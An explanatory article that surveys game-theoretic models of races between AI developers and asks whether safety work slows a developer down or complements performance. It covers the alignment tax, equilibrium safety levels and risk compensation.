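# Does safety slow an AI developer down? Tradeoff and complementarity in models of technology races

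## A simple race model and the assumption that safety costs speed

In a technology race, several companies or states work towards the same invention, and most of the reward goes to whoever gets there first. Economists have modelled patent races since at least 1979, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds on that work to model competition between developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Models of races towards powerful AI add the danger that the winning system will cause a disaster that harms everybody, including the winner. The chance of that disaster depends on how much care the winner took.

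Most of these models also assume that a racer, meaning a company or state that competes to be first with a powerful AI system, has to give up some performance to become safer. Performance means whatever decides who wins, whether speed, a score, or the capability of the system. This assumption leads to the best-known prediction in the field, that rivals will cut safety to win.

Whether safety slows a developer down probably depends on the kind of safety work, the developer and the period considered. Training a system to follow instructions more faithfully and holding back a finished system for two months of testing are both safety work, but there is little reason to expect them to have the same effect on speed. A developer faces a tradeoff when more safety lowers performance, while safety and performance are complementary when more safety raises performance.

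### The model

Much of the literature starts from the simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

There are n racers (the authors write "teams"). Each has a capability c, which is roughly how fast it could build the AI with its talent and money if it took no precautions at all. Chance fixes this number for each racer separately, somewhere between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each racer then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is

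score = c − s

and the racer with the highest score builds its AI first. With probability s the winner's project succeeds. With probability 1 − s it ends in disaster. Only the winner's precautions matter for this, because nobody else's system arrives first.

A racer values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much worse the racer finds a rival's safe victory than its own. The racer does not care who wins if e = 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of an enmity of 0.4, which means that a racer regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster.

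Going from no safety to full safety always lowers a racer's score by one point, and the maximum capability µ determines how much that point matters. If µ is 10, racers' capabilities typically differ by several points, so one point seldom changes the order. If µ is 0.1, their capabilities are almost equal, and whoever skimps on safety a little more than the rest will win.

### How much safety the racers choose

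Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices (one per racer) in which no racer could do better by changing its choice while the others keep theirs. They solve the model under different assumptions about what the racers know. In the simplest case, no racer knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

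Suppose all n racers choose the same safety level s, so each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one racer cuts its safety by a small amount ε while the others stay at s.

The cut raises the racer's score by ε, which changes the result only if the racer would otherwise have lost to its best rival by less than ε. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and µ, the chance of this is about ε/µ, however many rivals there are.

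A racer that wins instead of losing gains the expected value of its own project, s, and gives up the expected value of a rival's equally safe project, (1 − e)s. The difference is s·e, so the cut brings an expected gain of ε·s·e/µ.

The cut also carries an expected loss of ε/n. With probability 1/n the racer would have won anyway, and in that case the cut raises its project's chance of disaster by ε.

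At the equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

s·e/µ = 1/n, and therefore s = µ/(en).

This holds as long as µ/(en) is below 1. Otherwise every racer chooses full safety. If the common safety level were above µ/(en), racers would gain more than they lost by cutting safety, so they would keep cutting. If it were below, they would do better to add safety.

With µ = 1 and e = 1, the formula reduces to s = 1/n. Two racers each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the probability of disaster is 50%. With five racers, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the probability of disaster rises to 80%.

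The two-racer case shows why the outcome is a trap. At s = 0.5, each racer wins half the time and succeeds in half of its wins, for an expected payoff of 0.25. If one racer drops to 0.4 while the other stays at 0.5, it wins 59.5% of the time but its payoff falls to 0.238, and if it rises to 0.6 instead, it wins 40.5% of the time and gets 0.243. Neither racer can therefore gain by changing its safety level alone, although each would receive 0.5, twice as much, if both chose full safety.

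The racers cannot stay at full safety without some agreement. Against a fully safe rival, a racer does best at a safety level of about 0.82. The best reply to 0.82 is about 0.70, and the replies after that are roughly 0.62, 0.57 and 0.54, approaching 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues call this process, in which each racer cuts its precautions slightly in response to the other's last cut, a ratchet.

Other values of enmity and µ change the result a good deal:

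| Maximum capability µ | Enmity e | Racers n | Safety chosen s | Probability of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.4 | 60% |

The zeros result from the model's scale, on which full safety is possible and takes exactly one point off a racer's score. They are not a forecast for any real race. Only the direction of the changes might carry over. In the model, the risk of disaster rises with enmity and, in most cases, with the number of racers. It falls as µ rises, because racers gain less from skimping on safety when capability decides the race.

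### What happens when racers know more

The rule about the number of racers has an exception when each racer knows only its own capability. A racer with capability x then chooses a safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker racers take more risk. The strongest racer still wins, so a disaster requires every racer to be weak, which becomes less likely as the number of racers grows.

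At low µ this effect is too small to matter. With enmity at 0.5 and µ = 1, the formulas give a disaster risk of 56% for two racers and 72% for five. At µ = 5 the order reverses, with a risk of 3% for two racers and about 1.3% for five. So having more racers can be slightly safer, but only where the race was already fairly safe.

When every racer knows everyone's capability, the leader's choice of safety level depends on the capability gap, Δ, between it and the runner-up. The leader chooses s = Δ/e, again up to a maximum of 1, which is the highest safety level at which the runner-up has no reason to undercut it. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, for example, the leader chooses 0.4. The runner-up would have to go below 0.2 to overtake, and winning at 0.2 would be worth 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth the same, half of 0.4. Closer races are therefore more dangerous in this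 version, and adding racers narrows the gap on average.

The model's claim that attracted most attention is that racers who know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, are always at least as safe as racers who know only their own or everyone's. With µ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two racers face a disaster risk of 50% if they know nothing and 67% with either kind of knowledge. Which kind is worse depends on the parameters. If e is 0.5 instead, the risk is 56% when racers know only their own capability and 42% when they know everyone's.

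This is also the prediction with the weakest support from later work. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) report in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* that, in a model by Emery-Xu and colleagues (2022), making capabilities public reduces risk unless the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners comes close to guaranteeing victory. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion in which Armstrong took part, raised a separate objection that the simple race model has each racer pick one safety level and keep it until the end, whereas the leaders of a real laboratory might invest much more in safety once they came to believe their own work was dangerous. Knowing about their own progress would then have a benefit that the model leaves out.

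Armstrong and colleagues listed several refinements they had not made, such as imprecise information and enmity that varies between teams. In the journal version of *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) said the results would have practical value only if they also held in more realistic models.

### The minus sign

Bova and colleagues, who reuse the model to study a pledge by AI firms to donate extreme profits, make explicit that the score c − s assumes that meeting the technical standards for higher safety is costly and that this cost slows the racer down. Armstrong and colleagues build this assumption into the score and work out its consequences without arguing for it.

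Much of the model's result depends on the minus sign in the score. In the derivation above, cutting safety by ε adds ε/n to the risk of disaster, whatever the sign. The only reason to cut is the extra ε of score. Without it, even a purely selfish racer with maximal enmity would choose full safety, since it gains nothing from a disaster. Enmity, the number of racers and µ all affect the outcome through the incentive to cut safety that the minus sign creates.

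A more general form of the score is c − τs, where τ is the amount by which one unit of safety lowers the score. Armstrong and colleagues fix τ at 1. If τ were near zero, safety would barely slow a racer down, and if it were negative, more safety would make a racer faster.

The variable s also stands for both the precautions that prevent a disaster and the precautions that slow the racer down, so in the model these are the same precautions, in the same proportion. In practice, some safety work might prevent disasters without slowing the developer, and some might slow it a lot while doing very little to prevent them. No single value of τ can represent both kinds, which is a reason to be careful with any claim that safety work in general slows a developer by a particular amount.

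A different commenter in *AI arms race* came close to questioning whether safety slows developers down at all. He expected that a computer system that brings in new programs on its own would fill up with useless and malicious ones unless there was some control over what came in. If AI resembled this, he suggested, developers would have to be safe in at least some respects to be effective. This forum remark about a hypothetical design isn't evidence, but it is a clear early statement of the alternative view.

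The assumption is still in use. In the race game of *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a company that develops safely in a given round advances by 1 step and pays a cost, while a company that develops unsafely advances by 1.5. Unsafe development is therefore always better within a round, and its only drawback is that the risk of a setback builds up over the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* treats competitive underinvestment in safety as a familiar mechanism and focuses on measuring its size. Jensen and colleagues relax the assumption by allowing the parameter that governs the tradeoff in their model to be zero or negative.

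### Three meanings of complementarity

The word "complementarity" needs some care, because economists use it for things that have little to do with whether safety speeds up a racer.

Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, call two activities complements if doing more of one increases the returns to doing more of the other, an idea they credit to the economist Edgeworth. For smooth functions, this means that the payoff's mixed partial derivative is zero or positive. Suppose an AI system earns its developer an amount equal to its capability times the probability that it works without an accident. Doubling capability from 10 to 20 then adds 5 if that probability is 0.5, and 9 if it is 0.9. Safety therefore makes spending on capability more productive, even if every unit of safety delays the release. Safety can also raise performance without making capability more productive.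 If a racer's score were c + 0.3s, where c is capability and s is safety, an extra unit of capability would add exactly one point at any level of safety.

Milgrom and Roberts wanted to explain why Western firms that copied single features of Japanese companies often got poor results. When practices fit together, adopting one alone can make performance worse even though adopting the whole set would improve it. The same is plausibly true of safety practices, so measuring how much a precaution slows a development process built without it may overstate how much it would slow a process designed around it.

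The other economic usage concerns rivals. *Multimarket Oligopoly*, by Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, analysed how a firm's action in one market changes its competitors' strategies, and introduced the distinction between strategic complements and strategic substitutes. Choices are strategic complements if one firm doing more of something gives its competitors a reason to do more of it too. If safety choices are strategic complements, one racer's caution makes caution more attractive to its rivals.

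Safety choices can be strategic complements even when safety costs speed. In the two-racer example, safety lowers each racer's score, but the best reply to a rival with a safety level of 0.82 is safer than the best reply to a rival at 0.62. This response drives the downward ratchet in safety, and it would also let an agreement raise both racers' safety. Evidence that developers copy each other's safety practices therefore does not show whether those practices slow them down.

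From here on, "complementarity" without further qualification means that more safety raises the racer's own performance.

### The alignment tax

Outside the formal models, people who work on AI safety usually call the cost of safety an "alignment tax" or "safety tax". Alignment is the effort to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines the tax as the extra cost of ensuring that a system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned alternative. This cost can take the form of money, developers' time, additional computing or lower performance.

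Jensen and colleagues credit the term to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, but the idea seems to be older. *Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes* attributes it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, and says Christiano popularized the term. The reading list in EA Forum's *Alignment tax* fits this account. It includes a February 2017 page by Yudkowsky titled "Aligning an AGI adds significant development time", and it dates the Christiano talk it cites to April 2020. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system with broadly human-level abilities.) Yudkowsky's title already contains the assumption behind the minus sign, in the form of a delay.

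Christiano distinguished two ways of dealing with the tax. One is to get developers to accept it, for instance by persuading individual companies or helping groups of them coordinate. The other is to reduce it, either by advancing kinds of AI that are easier to align or by making existing kinds easier to align.

Paying the tax and reducing it both have counterparts in the race model. Paying it means accepting a lower score, which racers will do more readily if enmity is low or if an agreement keeps their safety levels above the Nash equilibrium. Armstrong and colleagues recommended steps of this sort, including trust-building, shared technology and mergers between projects. Reducing the tax means lowering τ. The closest they came to proposing this was to suggest steering research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage, although they expressed it in terms of µ.

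A tax can also take several forms at once. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, separates the loss of performance compared with an unaligned system, the effort and expense of alignment, and the delay before a trained model is ready for release. A company with plenty of money may hardly notice the expense but still lose the race through a delay of a few months. A state that wants a system for its own use may tolerate the delay but refuse any loss of performance. The score c − s represents all three taxes with one subtraction.

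Describing safety as a tax also leaves out precautions that make a system better at its job. The LessWrong entry on the alignment tax gives a range from "No Tax", where an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, to "Max Tax", where alignment destroys all performance and is in effect impossible. It says the truth is probably somewhere in between. The best outcome on this scale is that safety leaves performance unchanged.

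## How models make safety slow a racer

The score c − s in the simple race model does not specify what safety uses up. In later models, safety slows a racer because it makes each step take longer, because it competes with speed for the same budget, or because the only way to be safe is to wait. Each case would need a different change for safety to help a racer.

### Slower steps

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) divide the race into W development steps. In every round, a racer chooses between safe and unsafe development. Safe development costs an amount of money c (in the simple race model, c stood for capability) and moves the racer forward one step. Unsafe development costs nothing and moves the racer forward v steps, where v is greater than 1 (the paper writes s for this speed). A racer that is always safe needs W rounds to finish, and one that is always unsafe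 needs W/v.

In each round, racers divide a benefit b in proportion to their speed. The first to complete the last step receives a much larger prize B, which racers split if they finish together. Unsafe development carries a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything the racer has earned. A racer that is unsafe in half of the rounds runs half of this risk. In the main version of the model, the setback hurts only the racer that caused it, unlike the disaster in the simple race model. Others may also find out about unsafe work, in which case the racer loses that round's benefit.

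Han and colleagues model a population of 100 racers who meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever is doing better instead of calculating their own best choice. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and then repeat their rival's last move.

The number of steps W determines which reward matters more. Suppose the prize B is 10,000 and the benefit b is 4 per round. In a race of 100 steps, the prize is worth 100 per step, so the benefit matters little. In a race of a million steps, the prize is worth only 0.01 per step, and racers do better to focus on the benefit they earn each round.

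In a short race, the results come down to two thresholds for p. Payoffs are averages per round, so finishing sooner raises them. Leaving out the small benefits, the payoffs are:

- Two safe racers get B/(2W) each.
- Two unsafe racers get (1 − p)·vB/(2W) each.
- An unsafe racer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, for (1 − p)·vB/W, and the safe racer gets nothing.

Two safe racers are therefore better off than two unsafe ones if (1 − p)v is below 1, or p > 1 − 1/v. But safe development spreads through the population, roughly, if a safe racer earns more than an unsafe one when each is equally likely to meet either type. Adding up the payoffs gives the condition 1 > 3v(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/(3v).

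With v = 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. If the risk of a setback is above 78%, racers choose safety voluntarily. If it is below 33%, they choose unsafe development and are better off doing so. Between the thresholds, all racers would be better off if they all developed safely, but unsafe development spreads anyway. For a short race, Han and colleagues recommend regulation that enforces safety only in this middle zone. With more than two racers, the middle zone expands and the zone of voluntary safety disappears, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe racer, who then wins.

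The thresholds depend surprisingly little on the size of the speed advantage. If unsafe development were only 1% faster (v = 1.01), the formulas imply that it would still spread at any risk below 67%, although racers would be collectively better off developing safely at any risk above 1%. If it were 1% slower, the safe racer would take the whole prize, and safety would spread at every level of risk. The jump occurs because whoever finishes first takes the entire prize, however small the margin. So in a short winner-takes-all race, it matters much more whether safety slows a racer at all than by how much.

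The money cost c does not appear in either threshold. It matters only in long races, where speed has no effect on the boundaries. With b = 4, c = 1 and no risk of being found out, two safe racers each earn 1 per round, while two unsafe racers each earn 2(1 − p). Unsafe development is then better for both as long as p is below 50%. Han and colleagues conclude that governments should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races. This conclusion depends on their measure of welfare, which is the racers' average payoff. They also examine setbacks that the racers share, but they do not count harm to people outside the race.

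Safety would help in this model only if unsafe development were slower overall, for example because skipped precautions led to extra work later. At v = 1.5, an unsafe racer loses its advantage once repairs and repeated work add 50% to the number of steps. Han and colleagues mention that unsafe behaviour might lengthen the race in this way, but leave it for future work.

### A shared budget

Safety might also slow a company by taking up engineers and computers it could have used to go faster. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) have each company divide limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which delays arrival but lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that hits everyone. The tradeoff follows from the limit on resources, without a separate assumption that careful work is slow.

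Their main result is that when the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes into speed and the risk of doom once AGI arrives goes up. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, reports Dziuda's explanation that more companies make the race riskier as they try to outpace one another.

An example much simpler than their model shows the mechanism. Suppose n companies hold equal shares of one unit of resources, and each divides its share between speed and safety. A company's chance of winning is its fraction of total spending on speed. The probability that the winner's system is safe equals the amount the winner spent on safety. A company earns 1 if it wins with a safe system, and nothing otherwise.

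At the Nash equilibrium, each company puts a fraction (n − 1)/(2n − 1) of its budget into speed, which is one third with two companies and four ninths with five. Going from two companies to five raises total spending on speed from 0.33 to 0.44 and cuts the winner's spending on safety from 0.33 to 0.11, so the probability of disaster rises from 67% to 89%. This happens partly because each company has a smaller budget and partly because each has more incentive to spend on speed. Spending on speed takes chances of winning away from rivals, and rivals hold a larger share of those chances when there are more companies.

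Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size. When there are more companies than this, their expected payoff from reaching AGI turns from positive to negative, but they still race. According to UChicago Harris, they do so because a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

Giving every company more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on the risk of doom depends on this cutoff. The risk falls when there are fewer companies than the cutoff, because they put some of the extra resources into safety, and rises when there are more. A limit on computing power could therefore make a race between a few companies more dangerous, even while slowing it down. This implies a policy of reducing the number of competitors and giving more support to those that remain.

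Other models agree only in part. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also finds that racers deploy AGI at a negative expected value, but in that model a larger catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which they do so. That result depends on the belief that coming second means certain doom, which leaves a racer with little to lose. The effect of adding competitors is less settled. Polborn (2025), who co-wrote the shared-budget model, had earlier analysed a contest in which players engage in an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises when there are at least two competitors, but adding more makes the players less reckless. So the claim that fragmentation is dangerous probably doesn't apply to every kind of race.

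Whether safety slows a lab's research also depends on what else draws on the same budget. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a lab divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. It could then do more safety research by serving fewer customers, which would reduce its revenue but not slow its capability research.

Even taking computing directly from capability research delays a lab less than proportionally. The paper's baseline is a scenario, not an estimate, in which labs go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every domain. This takes 18 months if half of all computing goes to capability research and 5% to safety. Halving the research share to 25% extends it to 22.1 months. The delay is fairly short because computing capacity keeps growing, so a slower lab has more of it when it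 reaches the later stages. By the same formula, raising the safety share from 5% to 10%, all of it taken from capability research, would add about 0.6 months.

A larger safety budget would not be enough on its own, even though it slows a lab only slightly. Requiring every lab to put 25% of its computing into safety would lower the probability of catastrophe in the racing scenario from 75% to 53.6%, while an agreement on a common pace would lower it to 4.1%. Much of the danger in this model comes from moving fast, and computing used for safety offsets only some of it.

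Under a shared budget, spending on safety can help a racer only if it brings some return, such as more productive capability research or customers who could pay more for a safer system. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) assumes that companies that build products on an AI model bear costs when the model is unsafe, so its provider can charge them more for a safer one.

### Waiting for safety to catch up

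Developers can't buy some precautions, however much they spend. If nobody yet knows how to control a certain kind of system, a developer can only wait until somebody finds out. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses a race of this kind. They wrote it in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slower pace so that safety research could catch up.

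Two racers each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (full speed), and can change it at any moment. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or of institutional preparedness, advances at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, that neither racer can influence. There is no danger as long as the more capable of the two systems is below the threshold. When that system is above the threshold, a disaster that ends both racers' profits can occur at any time, and the hazard (the rate at which disasters occur) stays the same or rises as the system gets further above it.

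Development itself costs nothing. A racer's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. Safety therefore costs a racer only the profit it loses by going slowly, including any it loses because its rival goes faster.

Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both go at full speed forever, with pacing, in which the two end up advancing together at the speed of the threshold. What the racers do depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the threshold worth the same as it is under the actual, possibly rising one. There are three regions:

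- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing from a tie at the threshold is not.
- If it lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The lower cutoff comes from comparing two racers at full speed with two at the threshold speed. When both race, each one's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β), and if the hazard is smaller than that, the racers themselves prefer both racing to both slowing down. The upper cutoff applies to one racer whose rival will go at full speed regardless. Slowing down alone lowers that racer's profit growth by (1 − g)α, because the rival's progress hurts it as much as before.

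If α = 2, β = 1 and the threshold moves at half of full speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9, so both racers would be better off pacing. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets a payoff of 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races too. Pacing can still be the better reply to a rival that will also pace.

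Faster safety research shortens a racer's wait and makes pacing easier to sustain. Both cutoffs contain the factor 1 − g, so they fall as the threshold speeds up. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, fast enough safety research removes the racing equilibrium. For example, at a constant hazard of 0.15, only racing is possible when g is 0.5, both outcomes are possible when g is 0.9, and only pacing is possible when g is 0.95.

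The result changes if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the gap. When the threshold moves almost at full speed, racers pull ahead of it only slowly, so the hazard stays low for a long time and deters racing less. This offsets part of the benefit of faster safety research. With α = 2, β = 1 and a discount rate of 3, the formulas imply that racing remains an equilibrium whenever the hazard rises by no more than about 4 per unit of gap, however close g comes to 1. Faster safety research would make pacing possible in some of these cases, but each racer would still have to believe that the other would pace.

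Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh consider a delay between building a system and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the system. A longer delay lets a racer build a larger lead before the rival can respond. When the hazard is in the intermediate range, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough.

All of this assumes that waiting reduces danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* includes a case in which waiting increases it. Suppose that using a system of a given capability carries a constant risk per month, that moving to a stronger system adds no risk, and that safety knowledge grows with time alone. Going slowly then adds months of exposure and increases the total risk. A pause helps if researchers learn enough during it to outweigh the extra exposure.

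For safety to help a racer in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the racer's own safety work would have to move the threshold, so that it could go faster without danger. It would also help if the market rewarded capability less once systems became too capable for the available means of control. In the model as written, profits keep growing with capability until the disaster.

### Releasing early and letting a rival go first

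Delay can also come after a system is finished, when the company decides whether to release it. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that can each release their system now or in a second period. Either system may be unsafe and cause a catastrophe, and the company responsible pays for only part of the harm. Releasing a system in the first period reveals whether it is safe, and the company can then withdraw it if it isn't. A company that waits can run a beta test, which gives a less certain answer, but if its rival releases first, the rival gets a larger share of the market.

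Choi and colleagues assume that the immediate payoff from releasing is negative, so a company that releases first does so for later profits. If beta tests are perfect, the two companies learn nothing from an early release and would earn the most in total if both waited. Each may still release early to secure the larger market share, but if both do, they take the risk and neither gains a lead.

Companies that build on similar methods have more reason to rush. A lead over a rival is worth having only if both systems are safe, because an unsafe system leaves the market anyway. If each system has a 50% chance of being safe and the two chances are independent, both are safe 25% of the time. If the systems have the same flaws, both are safe 50% of the time, so the expected gain from going first doubles.

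However, similarity also lets each company learn a lot about its own system from the other's release. If beta tests are poor, each may wait for its rival to take the risk of releasing first. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, because the companies would together earn more if both released early. As the probability that a system is unsafe rises, the outcome typically shifts from premature release to insufficient entry, and then to both companies rightly holding off on early release.

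Speed of release is thus a poor measure of safety in this model, because a small release can be the best available test. The argument depends heavily on the developer being able to withdraw an unsafe system before it does lasting damage. That assumption seems reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but much less so for a system that escapes its developer's control.

Reversing the first-mover advantage would be enough to make caution the better strategy. If customers preferred a tested system that came out later, a company would gain market share by waiting, and neither company would have a reason to rush.

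### How people play the race

There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 338 participants online and paired them as rival companies. Each round, participants chose either Safe, which moved their company forward by 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved it forward by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending before each further round, which made nine rounds on average.

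The payoffs in each round were as follows:

| Own choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

These are the payoffs in the 2019 race game of Han and colleagues with b = 4, c = 1 and v = 1.5, if unsafe play is never found out. The company that is ahead at the end also wins a prize of 100, which is far larger than any of these payoffs.

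Each Unsafe choice raised a participant's own risk of losing all earnings, which applied if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For instance, a participant in the 60% group who chose Unsafe half of the time had a 30% chance of losing everything after winning.

The experimenters had registered two main hypotheses in advance, and the data supported neither of them. Participants facing a maximum risk of 90% did not choose Unsafe significantly less often than those facing 60%. Nor did a separate test of people's willingness to take risks predict what they did in the race. (The experimenters added the 10% group later.)

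The finding in the title comes from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. Participants who had fallen behind chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead, but their rival's last move was a stronger predictor. In the fullest statistical model, for a participant who had just chosen Safe in a level race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe (p = 0.002).

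The effect of falling behind is weaker. When both companies had chosen Safe in the previous round, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step of lead (p = 0.048). The effect was not significant when the analysis left out participants' first-round choices (p = 0.113). For participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again rose slightly with each step of lead. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading these associations as causal. The finding that people respond to a rival's unsafe choices looks fairly solid, but the effect of falling behind needs an experiment designed to test it.

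These two results are evidence about how people react to a tradeoff between safety and speed, not about whether safety slows a developer down, because the experimenters imposed the speed advantage. Participants learned that Unsafe was 50% faster and paid more in every round. It would be interesting to see the same game with the speeds equal or reversed.

### Which results depend on the tradeoff

Some of the findings would hold even if safety did not slow development. Companies could still wait for a rival to test a risky technology. They could still race despite a negative expected value, provided AGI remained dangerous even with the best precautions. In long races, the choice between safe and unsafe development depends on money, not speed.

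The better-known predictions depend more heavily on the assumption that safety slows a developer. If safe steps were as fast as unsafe ones, an unsafe racer would no longer take the whole prize from a safe one. If safety spending did not reduce speed, splitting an industry would no longer draw resources away from safety. Racing past the safety threshold would no longer be attractive if waiting did not reduce profit.

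The models below also deal mainly with money and time. None of them separately represents the case where a safer system is ready just as soon but does its job less well. Jensen and colleagues come closer with a production function in which an exponent sets how much safety reduces performance.

| Form of the cost | Money | Time | Quality | Result that depends on the tradeoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
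| Score c − s (Armstrong and colleagues) | Not separated | Not separated | Not separated | Racers cut safety in response to each other |
| Slower steps (Han and colleagues) | c per safe round | 1 step per round instead of v | None | Unsafe development spreads in short races although all would be better off safe |
| Shared budget (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues) | Resources taken from speed | Later arrival | None | More companies put a larger share into speed |
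| Shared computing (*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*) | Computing taken from customers or research | 4.1 months if the research share is halved | None | Labs choose a faster pace than they would under a common rule |
| Moving safety threshold (Fudenberg and Koh) | Profit lost while going slowly | Waiting for the threshold | None | Racing remains an equilibrium at low and intermediate hazards |
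| Release date (Choi and colleagues) | Market share lost to an earlier rival | One period | None | Companies release too early |

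## Why cheaper safety may not make a race safer

Reducing how much a precaution slows racers down may not make the race safer, because a racer can use the improvement either to run less risk at the same performance or to reach higher performance at the same risk. Christiano proposed this kind of reduction as one of his two ways of dealing with the alignment tax, and it is the obvious remedy if racers cut safety because it slows them down.

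Risk compensation means taking more risk because a precaution has become cheaper or more effective. It differs from moral hazard, in which someone takes more risk because the harm will fall on another party (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, *Safety Not Guaranteed*). A racer that compensates may bear as much of the harm as before, but the same action has become less likely to cause it.

### The safety-performance tradeoff model

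Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe studied risk compensation between AI developers in a 2022 working paper. The research project Modeling Cooperation turned their safety-performance tradeoff (SPT) model into a web app. The project's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* introduces the app with a puzzle. In a hypothetical case, researchers discover how to align many AI systems with a fairly small loss in performance, and tell every company and government how to do it. The puzzle is how the systems that companies deploy several years later could be just as risky as before.

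The model starts from a curve that shows the highest performance a racer can reach at each level of safety. A racer that accepts more risk can expect to build a more capable system, as long as no disaster occurs. A safety discovery shifts the curve so that a system of any given performance is safer. If racers kept their performance the same, they would keep all of the added safety. But the discovery also makes higher performance less dangerous, so racers increase performance and lose some or all of the added safety.

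An example much simpler than the model itself shows how the safety benefit can be lost completely. Two racers each choose a level of performance p, and each one's chance of winning is its share of their total performance. Every point of performance adds k to the risk of disaster, so the winner's system is safe with probability 1 − kp. A racer earns 1 if it wins with a safe system and nothing otherwise.

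When the racers are evenly matched, a racer that raises its performance by 1% raises its chance of winning by about 0.5% and lowers the probability that its system is safe by kp/(1 − kp) percent. At the Nash equilibrium this gain and loss are equal, so the risk of disaster, kp, is one in three whatever the value of k.

If k is 1 percentage point, each racer chooses a performance of about 33, and the risk is about 33%. A discovery that halves k would cut the risk to 17% if performance stayed the same, but each racer doubles its performance to about 67, which brings the risk back to 33%.

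### The performance boundary

Modeling Cooperation uses the term "performance boundary" for a level of performance beyond which any further gain is prohibitively costly. A racer already at the boundary cannot use a safety discovery to improve its performance, so the discovery reduces risk instead.

The table continues the illustration with a boundary at 80 points and halves the risk per point three times:

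| Risk per point | Performance chosen | Risk if performance had not changed | Actual risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 33 | – | 33% |
| 0.5% | 67 | 17% | 33% |
| 0.25% | 80 | 17% | 20% |
| 0.125% | 80 | 10% | 10% |

Racers use the whole benefit of the first discovery to improve performance. They reach the boundary partway through the second, and use all of the third to improve safety. Modeling Cooperation's own graph has the same shape. Small discoveries do not improve safety until the cost of alignment has fallen far enough.

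Oddly, then, safety discoveries may be most useful when companies do not care much about safety. Careless companies are likely to be performing at the boundary already. Somewhat careful companies hold their performance well below it, so a small discovery may just encourage them to hold back less.

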